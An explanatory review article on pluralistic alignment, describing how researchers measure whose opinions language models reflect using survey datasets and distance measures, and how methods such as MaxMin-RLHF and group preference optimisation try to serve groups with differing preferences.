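# Modelling Diverse Human Values in Language Models with Group-Specific Components

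## What does it mean to model a population's values group by group?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment and drawing one according to those probabilities. To turn such a program into an assistant, companies train it further on people's judgments of which replies are better. This training is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The people who supply the judgments disagree, and the usual training methods fit the model to their average. Research on pluralistic alignment tries to preserve the disagreement. One approach divides a population into groups, builds a component to represent each group, and combines the components' answers.

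An average can hide disagreement within a population, as a survey question on abortion shows. In January 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 8,512 American adults whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most or illegal in all. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 185 Politics January Survey* (2026) reports shares of 23, 37, 28 and 11 percent, with 2 percent giving no answer (the total is 101 because of rounding). This list of shares is called a response distribution. More than six in ten respondents did not give the most common reply, "legal in most cases".

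Party explains part of the spread. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports from the same survey that 36 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners want abortion legal in all or most cases, against 84 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. But members of each party also disagree with one another. In Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion on Abortion*, moderate and liberal Republicans favour legal abortion by 53 to 47 percent, while conservative Republicans oppose it by 73 to 26 percent. RepublRepublicans' answers therefore form a distribution too, and a component that represents Republicans has to reproduce the whole distribution.

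### Ways to make a model answer for a group

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets them using a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as the writing of one community or the survey answers of one country.

Prompting changes only the text the model receives, not its weights. A persona is a prompt that describes a person or type of person for the model to answer as. In an example from *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a short biography of Juan, a 35-year-old marketing manager in Buenos Aires, and then three different opinions he might hold about air pollution. A prompt can also name the group directly. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) uses two versions, one asking the model to simulate a single answer from the group and the other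 asking it to state the probability of each answer. A researcher can obtain a model's response distribution by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, by sampling many answers and counting them, or by asking for percentages. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, caution that these are different quantities and that researchers should not use them interchangeably.

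Fine-tuning a full copy of a large model for every group takes a lot of storage. An adapter avoids this by adding a small set of trained weights to a frozen model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most common design, in which a layer that normally multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W computes Wx + BAx instead. W stays fixed and training changes only A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with r far smaller than d or k, sometimes as small as one or two. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, an adapter took about 35 megabytes, while a full copy took 350 gigabytes. The shared model plus a hundred adapters would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for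 Values Survey Simulation* (2026) assigns one adapter to each value of a demographic attribute, such as an age band, and combines several adapters into a profile.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model trained on those comparisons learns to score the preferred replies higher. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. With either method, pooling the raters loses the minority's preference. If 60 percent of raters prefer reply A and 40 percent prefer reply B, a single reward model scores A higher, and training pushes the language model towards A for everybody. Training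 one reward model per group preserves both preferences, but the system still needs a rule for choosing between them.

### The mixture formula

The link between a population's answers and those of its groups is a weighted average:

P(y | x) = Σ_g w_g(x) · P(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is one possible answer and g is a group. P(y | x, g) is the share of group g that gives answer y, and w_g(x) is the group's share of the people to whom the question applies. The sum runs over all groups, and the weights add up to one. The weights depend on x because the relevant population can change with the question. If a survey asks the same people every question, the weights are constant.

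Suppose two groups make up 60 and 40 percent of a population and say yes to a proposal at rates of 0.9 and 0.2. The population's rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. The group rates can't be worked out from this total, because two groups that both say yes at a rate of 0.62 would also produce it, as would groups at 1.0 and 0.05. A model's errors about its groups can therefore cancel and leave the total correct.

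Wu and Bodhwani's formula requires that the groups do not overlap, that they cover everyone, and that the figures come from one sampling frame, meaning the list or procedure from which a survey draws its respondents. Women and Republicans do not meet the first two conditions, because Republican women would be counted twice and men who are not Republicans would not be counted. Republicans and Democrats do not overlap, but they leave people out. In Pew's survey, 46 percent are Republican or lean that way and 47 percent are Democratic or lean that way. With support for legality at 0.36 and 0.84, these groups contribute 0.56 to the overall 0.60. The remaining 7 percent must supply the other 0.04, which implies that about 57 percent of them favour legality, though rounding in the published shares could move that estimate by more than ten points.

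Errors from mixing sampling frames are harder to notice. *Americans’ Views on Abortion Legality in 2026* (2026), which reports a survey by the polling organisation PRRI, puts support for legal abortion at 82 percent among Democrats, 61 percent among independents, 37 percent among Republicans and 58 percent overall. PRRI reports independents separately, whereas Pew assigns those who lean towards a party to that party. Combining PRRI's rates with Pew's weights yields a plausible 60 percent, two points above PRRI's own total, but this figure describes no population that either organisation surveyed.

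A system made of components combines predictions in the same way. Each P(y | x, g) is the prediction of one component, and the w's are mixture weights that a designer sets. These weights need not equal population shares, so the designer has to decide how much weight each group gets. Equal weights, for example, would change the 0.62 above to 0.55.

### Three aims, and the people who define success

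"Representing diverse values" can mean several things, and the field now uses the definitions that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave in *Position*. A model shows Overton pluralism if its response contains every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A model shows steerable pluralism if it can answer faithfully from a requested perspective, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. It shows distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a stated population does.

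On the abortion question, the three aims call for different tests.

To measure Overton pluralism, an evaluator lists the positions people hold and checks the model's response against the list. Wu and Bodhwani split the check into coverage, the share of the listed positions that appear in the response, and validity, the share of the response's positions that are on the list. A reply that sets out all four of Pew's positions and adds a fifth that nobody holds scores 4/4 on coverage and 4/5 on validity. A reply that gives only the two moderate positions scores 2/4 and 2/2. The 23/37/28/11 split affects neither score, only the earlier decision about whether a view held by 11 percent belongs on the list. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a minimum level of public support as one way to decide, and warn that a badly drawn Overton window produces false balance.

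A test of steerable pluralism needs evidence about the requested perspective. Suppose a model with no persona puts support for legality at 60 percent, and the same model puts it at 10 percent when told to answer as Republicans would. The persona has a large effect, but the real figure for Republicans is 36 percent, so the model's error has grown slightly, from 24 points too high to 26 points too low.

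Of the three definitions, only distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as the population does. A model that always answers "legal in most cases" fails, even though that answer is popular. One that draws a single answer at random in Pew's proportions meets this definition but fails the Overton test, because each person who consults it sees only one position. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition, and they do not think matching a population is always desirable. A distributionally faithful model repeats a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it, and a customer-support system has little use for varied answers.

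Each test also depends on the human reference, the people whose answers count as correct. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three kinds: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by social or demographic attributes. Saying that a model matches public opinion on abortion means little unless we know which public is meant. In their review of work up to October 2026, 29 papers specified both an aim and a human reference. Some papers covered several combinations of the two, so there were 38 combinations in total, 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. All four Overton cases used a whole population, so none of the papers tested a model against the range of views that a particular country or subgroup considers reasonable.

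A human reference is an estimate, and it becomes less precise as the groups get smaller. Pew's margin of error for its full sample of 8,512 is 1.4 percentage points. In a larger Pew study that broke abortion views down by state, the Delaware figure was based on 345 people and had a margin of 7.4 points. A model whose estimate differs from that figure by five points may therefore still be correct about Delaware's population.

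### Distances between distributions

Distributional tests, and many steerable ones, quantify how far a predicted distribution Q is from a human distribution P. Three measures recur in this literature.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|. It equals the amount of probability that must move between answers to turn Q into P.

Jensen-Shannon distance compares two distributions, P and Q, with their midpoint M = ½(P + Q). It is the square root of ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/M(y)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Without the square root, the quantity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and papers use similar abbreviations for both. KL(P‖Q) would be infinite whenever the model assigned zero probability to an answer that some people chose. Using the midpoint prevents that, and with natural logarithms the distance never exceeds about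 0.83.

Earth mover's distance takes account of the order of the answers. In the normalised version that Wu and colleagues use, the K answers sit at equal intervals on a line from 0 to 1, and the distance reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn P into Q. The calculation sums the absolute gaps between the running totals of P and Q at the first K − 1 answers, then divides by K − 1.

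We can compare the three by rounding the abortion distribution to 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, from "legal in all cases" to "illegal in all cases", and considering three wrong predictions.

| Prediction | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

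The first two predictions each misplace a tenth of the probability. The first puts it on the neighbouring answer, so the running totals differ only once, by 0.1, and the earth mover's distance is 0.1/3. The second puts it at the opposite end of the scale, so the totals differ by 0.1 three times and the distance triples. Total variation is the same for both. Jensen-Shannon distance is slightly higher for the second, but only because that prediction doubles a small share; the share's position on the scale has no effect.

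Earth mover's distance is the better choice for graded answers but is meaningless for unordered ones, such as a list of politicians. Wu and colleagues classed 59 percent of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, a widely used collection of international survey questions, as graded. They report Jensen-Shannon distance as their main measure because it applies to every question, and use earth mover's distance as a check. No single score is enough. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose answers split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a model that predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation is only 0.1, but the model assigns zero probability to an answer that one person in ten chose.

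Sorensen and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon distance to check whether the training that produces assistants makes a model less representative. On GlobalOpinionQA, every model they tested was further from the answers of people in the United States, Japan and Germany after this training than before. For the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. On a personality questionnaire, the distance also rose for every model except GPT-3, for which it fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 figures because they could not confirm how OpenAI had trained the two versions compared.

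### Four uses of subgroups

Researchers divide populations into groups for four purposes, and a result obtained for one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

Some researchers model each group's values to evaluate a language model. They build each group's response distribution from survey data and compare the model's answers with it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) does this, applying survey weights to the human data. The model need not contain anything that corresponds to the groups.

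Other researchers want to serve users with different preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 training method, uses data from groups with conflicting preferences and is designed to improve the outcome for the worst-served group. A system succeeds at this if people get replies they prefer, even if it doesn't predict how any group would answer a survey.

A third purpose is to simulate a population, usually to estimate answers that nobody has collected. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that takes a question, a group and a reference distribution, by default the national result, and predicts how the group's answers differ from it. If the learned adjustment is zero, the prediction is the same as the reference. The goal of such a system is to match real respondents' answers, not to be enjoyable to talk to.

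The fourth is to build a model out of parts that represent different groups. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system by Feng and colleagues, pairs a general language model with several smaller models, each fine-tuned on the writing of one community. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) point out in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* that, to present a range of views, the system also needs a model that merges the community models' outputs into one text. A developer can use such a system to serve users or to simulate a population, but neither task requires one. The European simulation, for example, uses a single fine-tuned model for all its groups and specifies the group in the input.

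## How have subgroups been used to measure whose opinions a model reflects?

Researchers measure whose opinions a single model reflects by asking it a survey's questions, grouping the human respondents by party, age, religion or country, and checking which group's answers are most similar to the model's. Two datasets from 2023 established this method.

### From a poll to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 15 of Pew's American Trends Panel polls. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. They prompt a model with a question and its lettered options, then rescale the probabilities of the letters to sum to one, ignoring all other continuations. They treat "Refused" separately because it has no position on a scale such as "a great deal" to "not at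 all". The letters received at least 30 percent of the probability on average, so the rescaling can discard a lot, but Santurkar and colleagues consider this share enough to rule out mere noise.

The score for how well a model's answer distribution matches a human one is one minus the normalised earth mover's distance, averaged over the questions. If every respondent picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and a model that always picks the fourth scores 0. Representativeness is this score when the prompt mentions no group, and steerability is the score when it does. Consistency is the share of topics on which the model's best-matching group is the same as its best-matching group overall.

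In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic poll of people's beliefs around the world. They scored similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and those of a country's respondents. They tested one model, made by the AI company Anthropic.

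*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the World Values Survey data at the level of individual respondents. Each of its more than 21 million records links one person's demographic attributes to their answer to one of 239 questions. For testing, it uses a smaller set of 36 questions and groups people by continent, education, and whether they live in an urban or rural area. This gives 46 usable groups, but each has only five sampled answers per question, so one person can change the share of a group giving a particular answer by 20 percentage points. The reported results therefore pool groups, for example by combining all urban respondents. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same small set to check whether personas produce plausible values.

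### Whose answers a model gives by default

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 demographic groups were closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

Training with human feedback changed the scores by political ideology. Of the three OpenAI models below, ada (350 million weights) and davinci (175 billion) were only pretrained, while text-davinci-003 was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

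| Respondents | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The pretrained models matched moderates best, and text-davinci-003 matched liberals best. OpenAI's feedback-trained models also leaned towards the views of people with high incomes and more education. This resembles the makeup of the raters OpenAI described for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues do not claim that the raters caused the lean, because OpenAI has not published who rated its production models. All nine models matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly.

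Text-davinci-003 scores lower than davinci on similarity to liberals, at 0.721 against 0.774. On most questions it put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, and no real group is that unanimous. To see whose most common answers it matched, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution until nearly all of it lay on the most common answer. The model matched the sharpened views of liberals and moderates well. It expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, so a study that recorded only top answers would have found it representative of Democrats.

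A high score can also be misleading. The smallest model, ada, has the best score in every row of the table. If a model spreads its probability widely, its answers are never very far from those of a divided population, so a good score need not reflect any knowledge of what people think. Zhao and colleagues checked for this with a baseline that gave every option the same probability. On their questions, it did better than two of the four models they tested, Alpaca and Vicuna, each with seven billion weights.

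A label such as "liberal" also does not fit a model on every subject. Consistency ranged from 0.39 to 0.62, and even text-davinci-003's answers on religion aligned with those of conservatives.

Durmus and colleagues compared opinions across countries and found that Anthropic's model was closest to respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. It was also far more certain than people are. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of respondents in the United States, 49 percent in Turkey and 83 percent in Russia chose the economy. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of human-feedback training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is evidence against assuming that such training automatically shifts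 a model toward liberal or Western opinions, though it doesn't refute the OpinionQA result, which concerned groups within one country and other companies' models.

### Asking the model to answer for a group

A skewed default would matter less if a prompt could correct it. Santurkar and colleagues tested this on 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. They gave the group's identity in the prompt as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a line of biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever prompt brought the model closest to the group's real answers. The scores are therefore optimistic, because a user who doesn't know those answers can't tell which prompt to choose.

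Prompting moved every model except ada modestly closer to the groups, but by a similar amount for each group, so the gaps between groups remained. With prompting, text-davinci-003 reached 0.767 for Democrats and 0.748 for Republicans. On the same questions, davinci reached 0.840 and 0.832.

Durmus and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt: the plain question, the question preceded by "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", and the question translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. Naming a country made the model's answers most similar to that country's, but the adjustment was rough, as one question shows. About 31 percent of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model's default figure was 0.8 percent, about 30 points too low. When asked to answer as a Russian, it gave 73.9 percent, about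 43 points too high, citing Orthodox Christian morality and traditional family values.

Translating the questions was less effective. The model's answers to questions in Russian were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. When asked in English about Turks' views on whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protest, the model replied that the government should be able to prevent such calls, which is the view of 57 percent of respondents in Turkey. When asked the same question in Turkish, it defended free speech.

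Zhao and colleagues found that demographic details helped the two stronger models they tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, and hurt the two weaker ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo came within an earth mover's distance of 0.2 of the human answers on 75 percent of the questions, but within 0.1 on only 33 percent. At the 0.1 threshold, it matched urban respondents better than rural ones, a difference that isn't visible in the combined score.

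### Does multiple choice misstate what a model would write?

All these results come from multiple-choice questions, which people rarely put to a chatbot. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the format matters using the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier papers that had given this test to language models used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models tested never picked an option, and no model picked one more than about three quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 argued both sides.

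They then asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, to write free text such as a blog post. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed under multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and no proposition showed the reverse. Small changes in wording also mattered. When GPT-3.5 was asked to state its opinion of the propositions instead of how it "perceives" them, its position on the test's map moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

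The objection is strong against treating a questionnaire score as a fact about a model's conversations. But GPT-3.5's free-text answers were also unstable. They contradicted each other across prompt versions on 13 of the 62 propositions, compared with 23 under multiple choice. The free-text prompts also required a clear stance, so some pressure to take sides remained. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend limiting claims to a particular setting and supporting them with tests that vary the wording.

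*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed answers, arguing that they are the only practical format for comparing millions of responses and citing evidence that a model's political lean keeps the same direction across questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' own data partly support the claim about direction, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map however the multiple-choice prompt was reworded. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of a skew than for its size. Santurkar and colleagues also found that reordering the options and changing the instructions shifted their scores slightly but left the overall trends in place.

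The other reply is that a multiple-choice target is legitimate when the purpose is to simulate people answering a survey, because the survey's options are the thing to predict. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) separates this purpose from evaluating a model. But *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that even in simulations, fixed options suppress minority views and topics the designer did not foresee. Among the simulation studies it counted, only 21 percent included any free text and 8 percent relied mainly on it for evaluation.

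### Open replies and online communities

A more direct way to answer the objection is to collect free text from the models and new preferences from people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among four replies to each. For most prompts, one reply reflected a value, another reflected the opposing value, a third balanced the two, and the fourth was a default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3. The analysis used two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

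People's choices varied widely within every country. When writing freely in English, the 21 models almost always expressed secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41 percent of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both contrasts. The models' tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

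This is good evidence that a skewed default isn't an artefact of multiple-choice questions. The 41 percent figure is less reliable. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply was more secular or more self-expressive than the balanced one, and it rarely called a tie. A slight lean therefore counted as much as a heavy one, which could push the models' scores towards the extremes. The main analysis also left out every case where a participant preferred the default Llama reply. The models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, are several generations old by late 2026.

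The human results on these everyday prompts looked similar across the five countries, although the same two contrasts clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about God, abortion and national pride. A model with one component per country would therefore miss most of the disagreement about everyday prompts.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses 6,919 Reddit communities as its subgroups instead of countries. In three of its four tasks, a model receives a written profile of a community and has to pick the reply its members liked best, predict how their approval divides among the replies, or write a reply in their style. In the fourth, it has to identify the community from a pattern of approval. DeepSeek-V3, the best of 17 models, picked the favourite reply 40 percent of the time from about four options. Accuracy was lower for communities with few subscribers.

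DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence when predicting how approval divides, yet its ranking of the replies was almost unrelated to the real one. Predicting nearly equal shares for every reply would produce that pattern, for the same reason that ada did well on OpinionQA. GPT-4o named the right community 84 percent of the time but kept 92 percent of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the approval data, so it was mostly recognising topics and wording. The approval figures are estimates, because Reddit publishes only each comment's net score and Lin and Wei had to infer the votes for and against.

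### From measuring to building

These studies established that models' default answers are skewed and that an overall score can hide errors about particular groups. Developers can test their models on the studies' datasets, and later systems made of components report scores on them. The studies don't explain how to build such a system. Durmus and colleagues state that they offer no road map, and suggest only general remedies such as more multilingual training text and more varied raters. Santurkar and colleagues warn against blindly training a model to maximise their scores.

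Zhang and colleagues also identify a fault in the training data. Developers usually collect preferences by sampling several replies from a model and asking people to choose one, but only 15 percent of sets of four replies sampled this way contained a traditional one, so people who preferred a traditional reply usually couldn't choose one. Asking one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent. They used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 of the prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides on a single request.

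Lin and Wei trained a model on their community data and found that it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model prompted with those individuals' demographic details. They used a single model for all the communities, with no separate component for any of them.

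## How have subgroups been used to serve users who want different things?

Users of a chat assistant want different things, such as a full explanation or a two-sentence answer, but the usual training method fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons of replies. Some researchers have tried to address this by defining groups in advance, and others by inferring groups from people's choices.

### How one reward model fails a minority

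Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each reply a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The odds depend only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2.2 means odds of about nine to one.

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer a long reply A to a short reply B nine times in ten, and the other 20 percent prefer B nine times in ten. Separate reward models would learn a reward gap between A and B of +2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of comparisons, so the best fit for a single model is a gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about +1.05, which has the wrong sign for the minority. If a developer uses the pooled model to predict which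 reply a rater will choose, it will be right 90 percent of the time for the majority and 10 percent for the minority.

The next stage of training makes the imbalance worse. The language model is trained to earn high scores, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, each reply's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its score, and then rescaled. If the original model gave A and B equally often, β = 1 would produce A 74 percent of the time, matching the raters' split. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the model gives A more than 99.9 percent of the time. This is consistent with the near-certainty that Santurkar and colleagues observed in text-davinci-003, although they did not test its cause.

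### Finding the groups and raising the worst-served one

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a theorem about this failure. They measure the difference between two groups as the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 0.8 in the example. With only two groups, each group's distance from the pooled preferences is that number times the other group's share. The minority is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 away from the pooled preferences, and the majority only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

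The proof then shows how this error affects the language model. It defines a group's alignment gap as the difference between the scores that the group's own reward model gives to two language models, one trained for that group alone and one trained on the pooled reward. For the group most unlike the rest, this gap has a positive lower bound, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

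Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is narrower than the name suggests because it assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features. The last step of the proof also omits a square, so the guaranteed gap is smaller than their formula states, though still above zero. When groups want opposite things, any single language model will fall short for at least one of them. This includes the model that MaxMin-RLHF trains, though the method changes which group that is.

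The method has two parts. The first finds the groups with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's comparisons together, then retrains each reward model on the comparisons from the people assigned to it. It repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The data doesn't need group labels, but it must record which comparisons came from the same person.

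The second part trains one language model for everybody. It follows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which is to maximise the welfare of the worst-off member of society. At each step, the algorithm computes the language model's average score from each group's reward model, then updates the language model to raise the score of the group with the lowest average. *MPO* (2025) describes an alternative in which the developer fixes a weight for each reward.

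In the example, with both groups' scores centred on zero, this procedure would lead the model to give A and B equally often, whatever the sizes of the groups. Giving A more often would lower the minority's average score. Each person would get the length they prefer half the time, unless the model could find a third reply that both groups liked fairly well.

The centring matters because adding a constant to every score in one group's reward model can change which group appears worst off, and therefore which group the training helps. The constant changes none of the model's predictions, because comparisons reveal only gaps between scores.

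Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. Four fifths of the simulated preferences favoured positive reviews, and one fifth favoured short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews but not to keep them short. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both preferences.

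The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and tested harder conflicts between groups. In one pair, one group wanted replies an elementary school student could understand and the other wanted replies only a PhD student in the field could understand. In another pair, one group wanted friendly, funny replies and the other wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated all the raters, following a one-line description of each group's taste. After four rounds, the algorithm had assigned every simulated user to the correct group.

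Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the sizes of the groups while training a single reward model. With equal numbers, the model predicted 67 percent of the first group's choices correctly and 70 percent of the second's. With ten users in the first group for every one in the second, it predicted 72 percent of the first group's choices and 42 percent of the second's, which is worse than chance. The overall accuracy they report, which counts both groups equally, fell from 69 to 57 percent. Weighted by the number of users, it would have stayed at 69 percent, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the drop in accuracy for the minority.

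The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4 as judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts.

| Training | Elementary | PhD | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

When majorities outnumbered minorities ten to one, ordinary training left the minorities worse off than no training did. MaxMin-RLHF served them better without visibly hurting the other groups. But its reward models came from data with equal numbers in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row. In that comparison, the second group gains eight points in one pair and three in the other, but with only 50 prompts, each prompt accounts for about two points. GPT-4 also both supplied the preferences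 and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm works when groups are uniform and clearly separated, but real groups rarely are.

### Predicting a group from a few answers

Training a reward model for every group takes a lot of data from each. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train one small network to predict any group's preferences from a handful of examples. The network is separate from the language model, which only converts each question and answer into a list of numbers.

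During training, the algorithm picks a group at random and splits its survey results in two. The network receives the questions, answers and preference scores from the first part and predicts the scores in the second. The split varies, so the network trains with few examples as well as many. The order of the examples doesn't affect its predictions, and it makes each prediction independently of the others. After training on many groups, it can make predictions for an unfamiliar group with no further training.

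Zhao, Dang and Grover tested it on 22 American demographic groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, training on 40, 60 or 80 percent of the groups and testing on the rest. The network was given 15 examples per group when paired with Alpaca and 20 when paired with Llama 2. On average, its predictions scored 7.1 percent better than the next best method on the American groups and 8.4 percent better on the countries. Fine-tuning the whole language model to learn from examples came close, but took about 4.7 times as long to train. Putting the examples in an ordinary prompt made the predictions for the American groups worse than giving no examples. Training a separate reward model on so few examples did worse than fine-tuning the language model for each group, perhaps because the reward model overfitted.

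The network also beat the other methods at predicting individuals, which is closer to what serving users requires. That test used 100 respondents from each of 15 surveys.

Each example for a group consists of a question and the share of the group that chose each answer, so someone has to poll the group first. The experiments tested the network's predictions on multiple-choice questions in English. A developer could use these predictions to train a language model or to choose among its replies, but the experiments didn't test whether people would prefer the result.

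### Disagreement inside a group

A reward model for one group can repeat the original problem on a smaller scale by favouring the group's majority. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, studied this with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Conflicting comparisons push the model in opposite directions, and the model ends up following the more common preference. For the least common opinions in the data, the model ranked responses in the wrong order, and the error grew as training went on.

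Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, separates what the group thinks from how to express it. The model first produces a marker for a belief b, such as "very bad", and then writes a reply that expresses it:

P(y | x) = Σ_b P(b | x) · P(y | x, b)

This is the mixture formula with beliefs in place of groups. One part of the training moves P(b | x) towards the share of each belief in the group. The other applies DPO to the replies, comparing them only with the belief held fixed, so that the preferences of people with different beliefs no longer conflict in training.

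Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn GlobalOpinionQA questions into short dialogues, with preferences that followed one country's survey answers at a time. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the country's answers and those of Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning means training the model to imitate example replies.

| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Group Distributional Preference Optimization |
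|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
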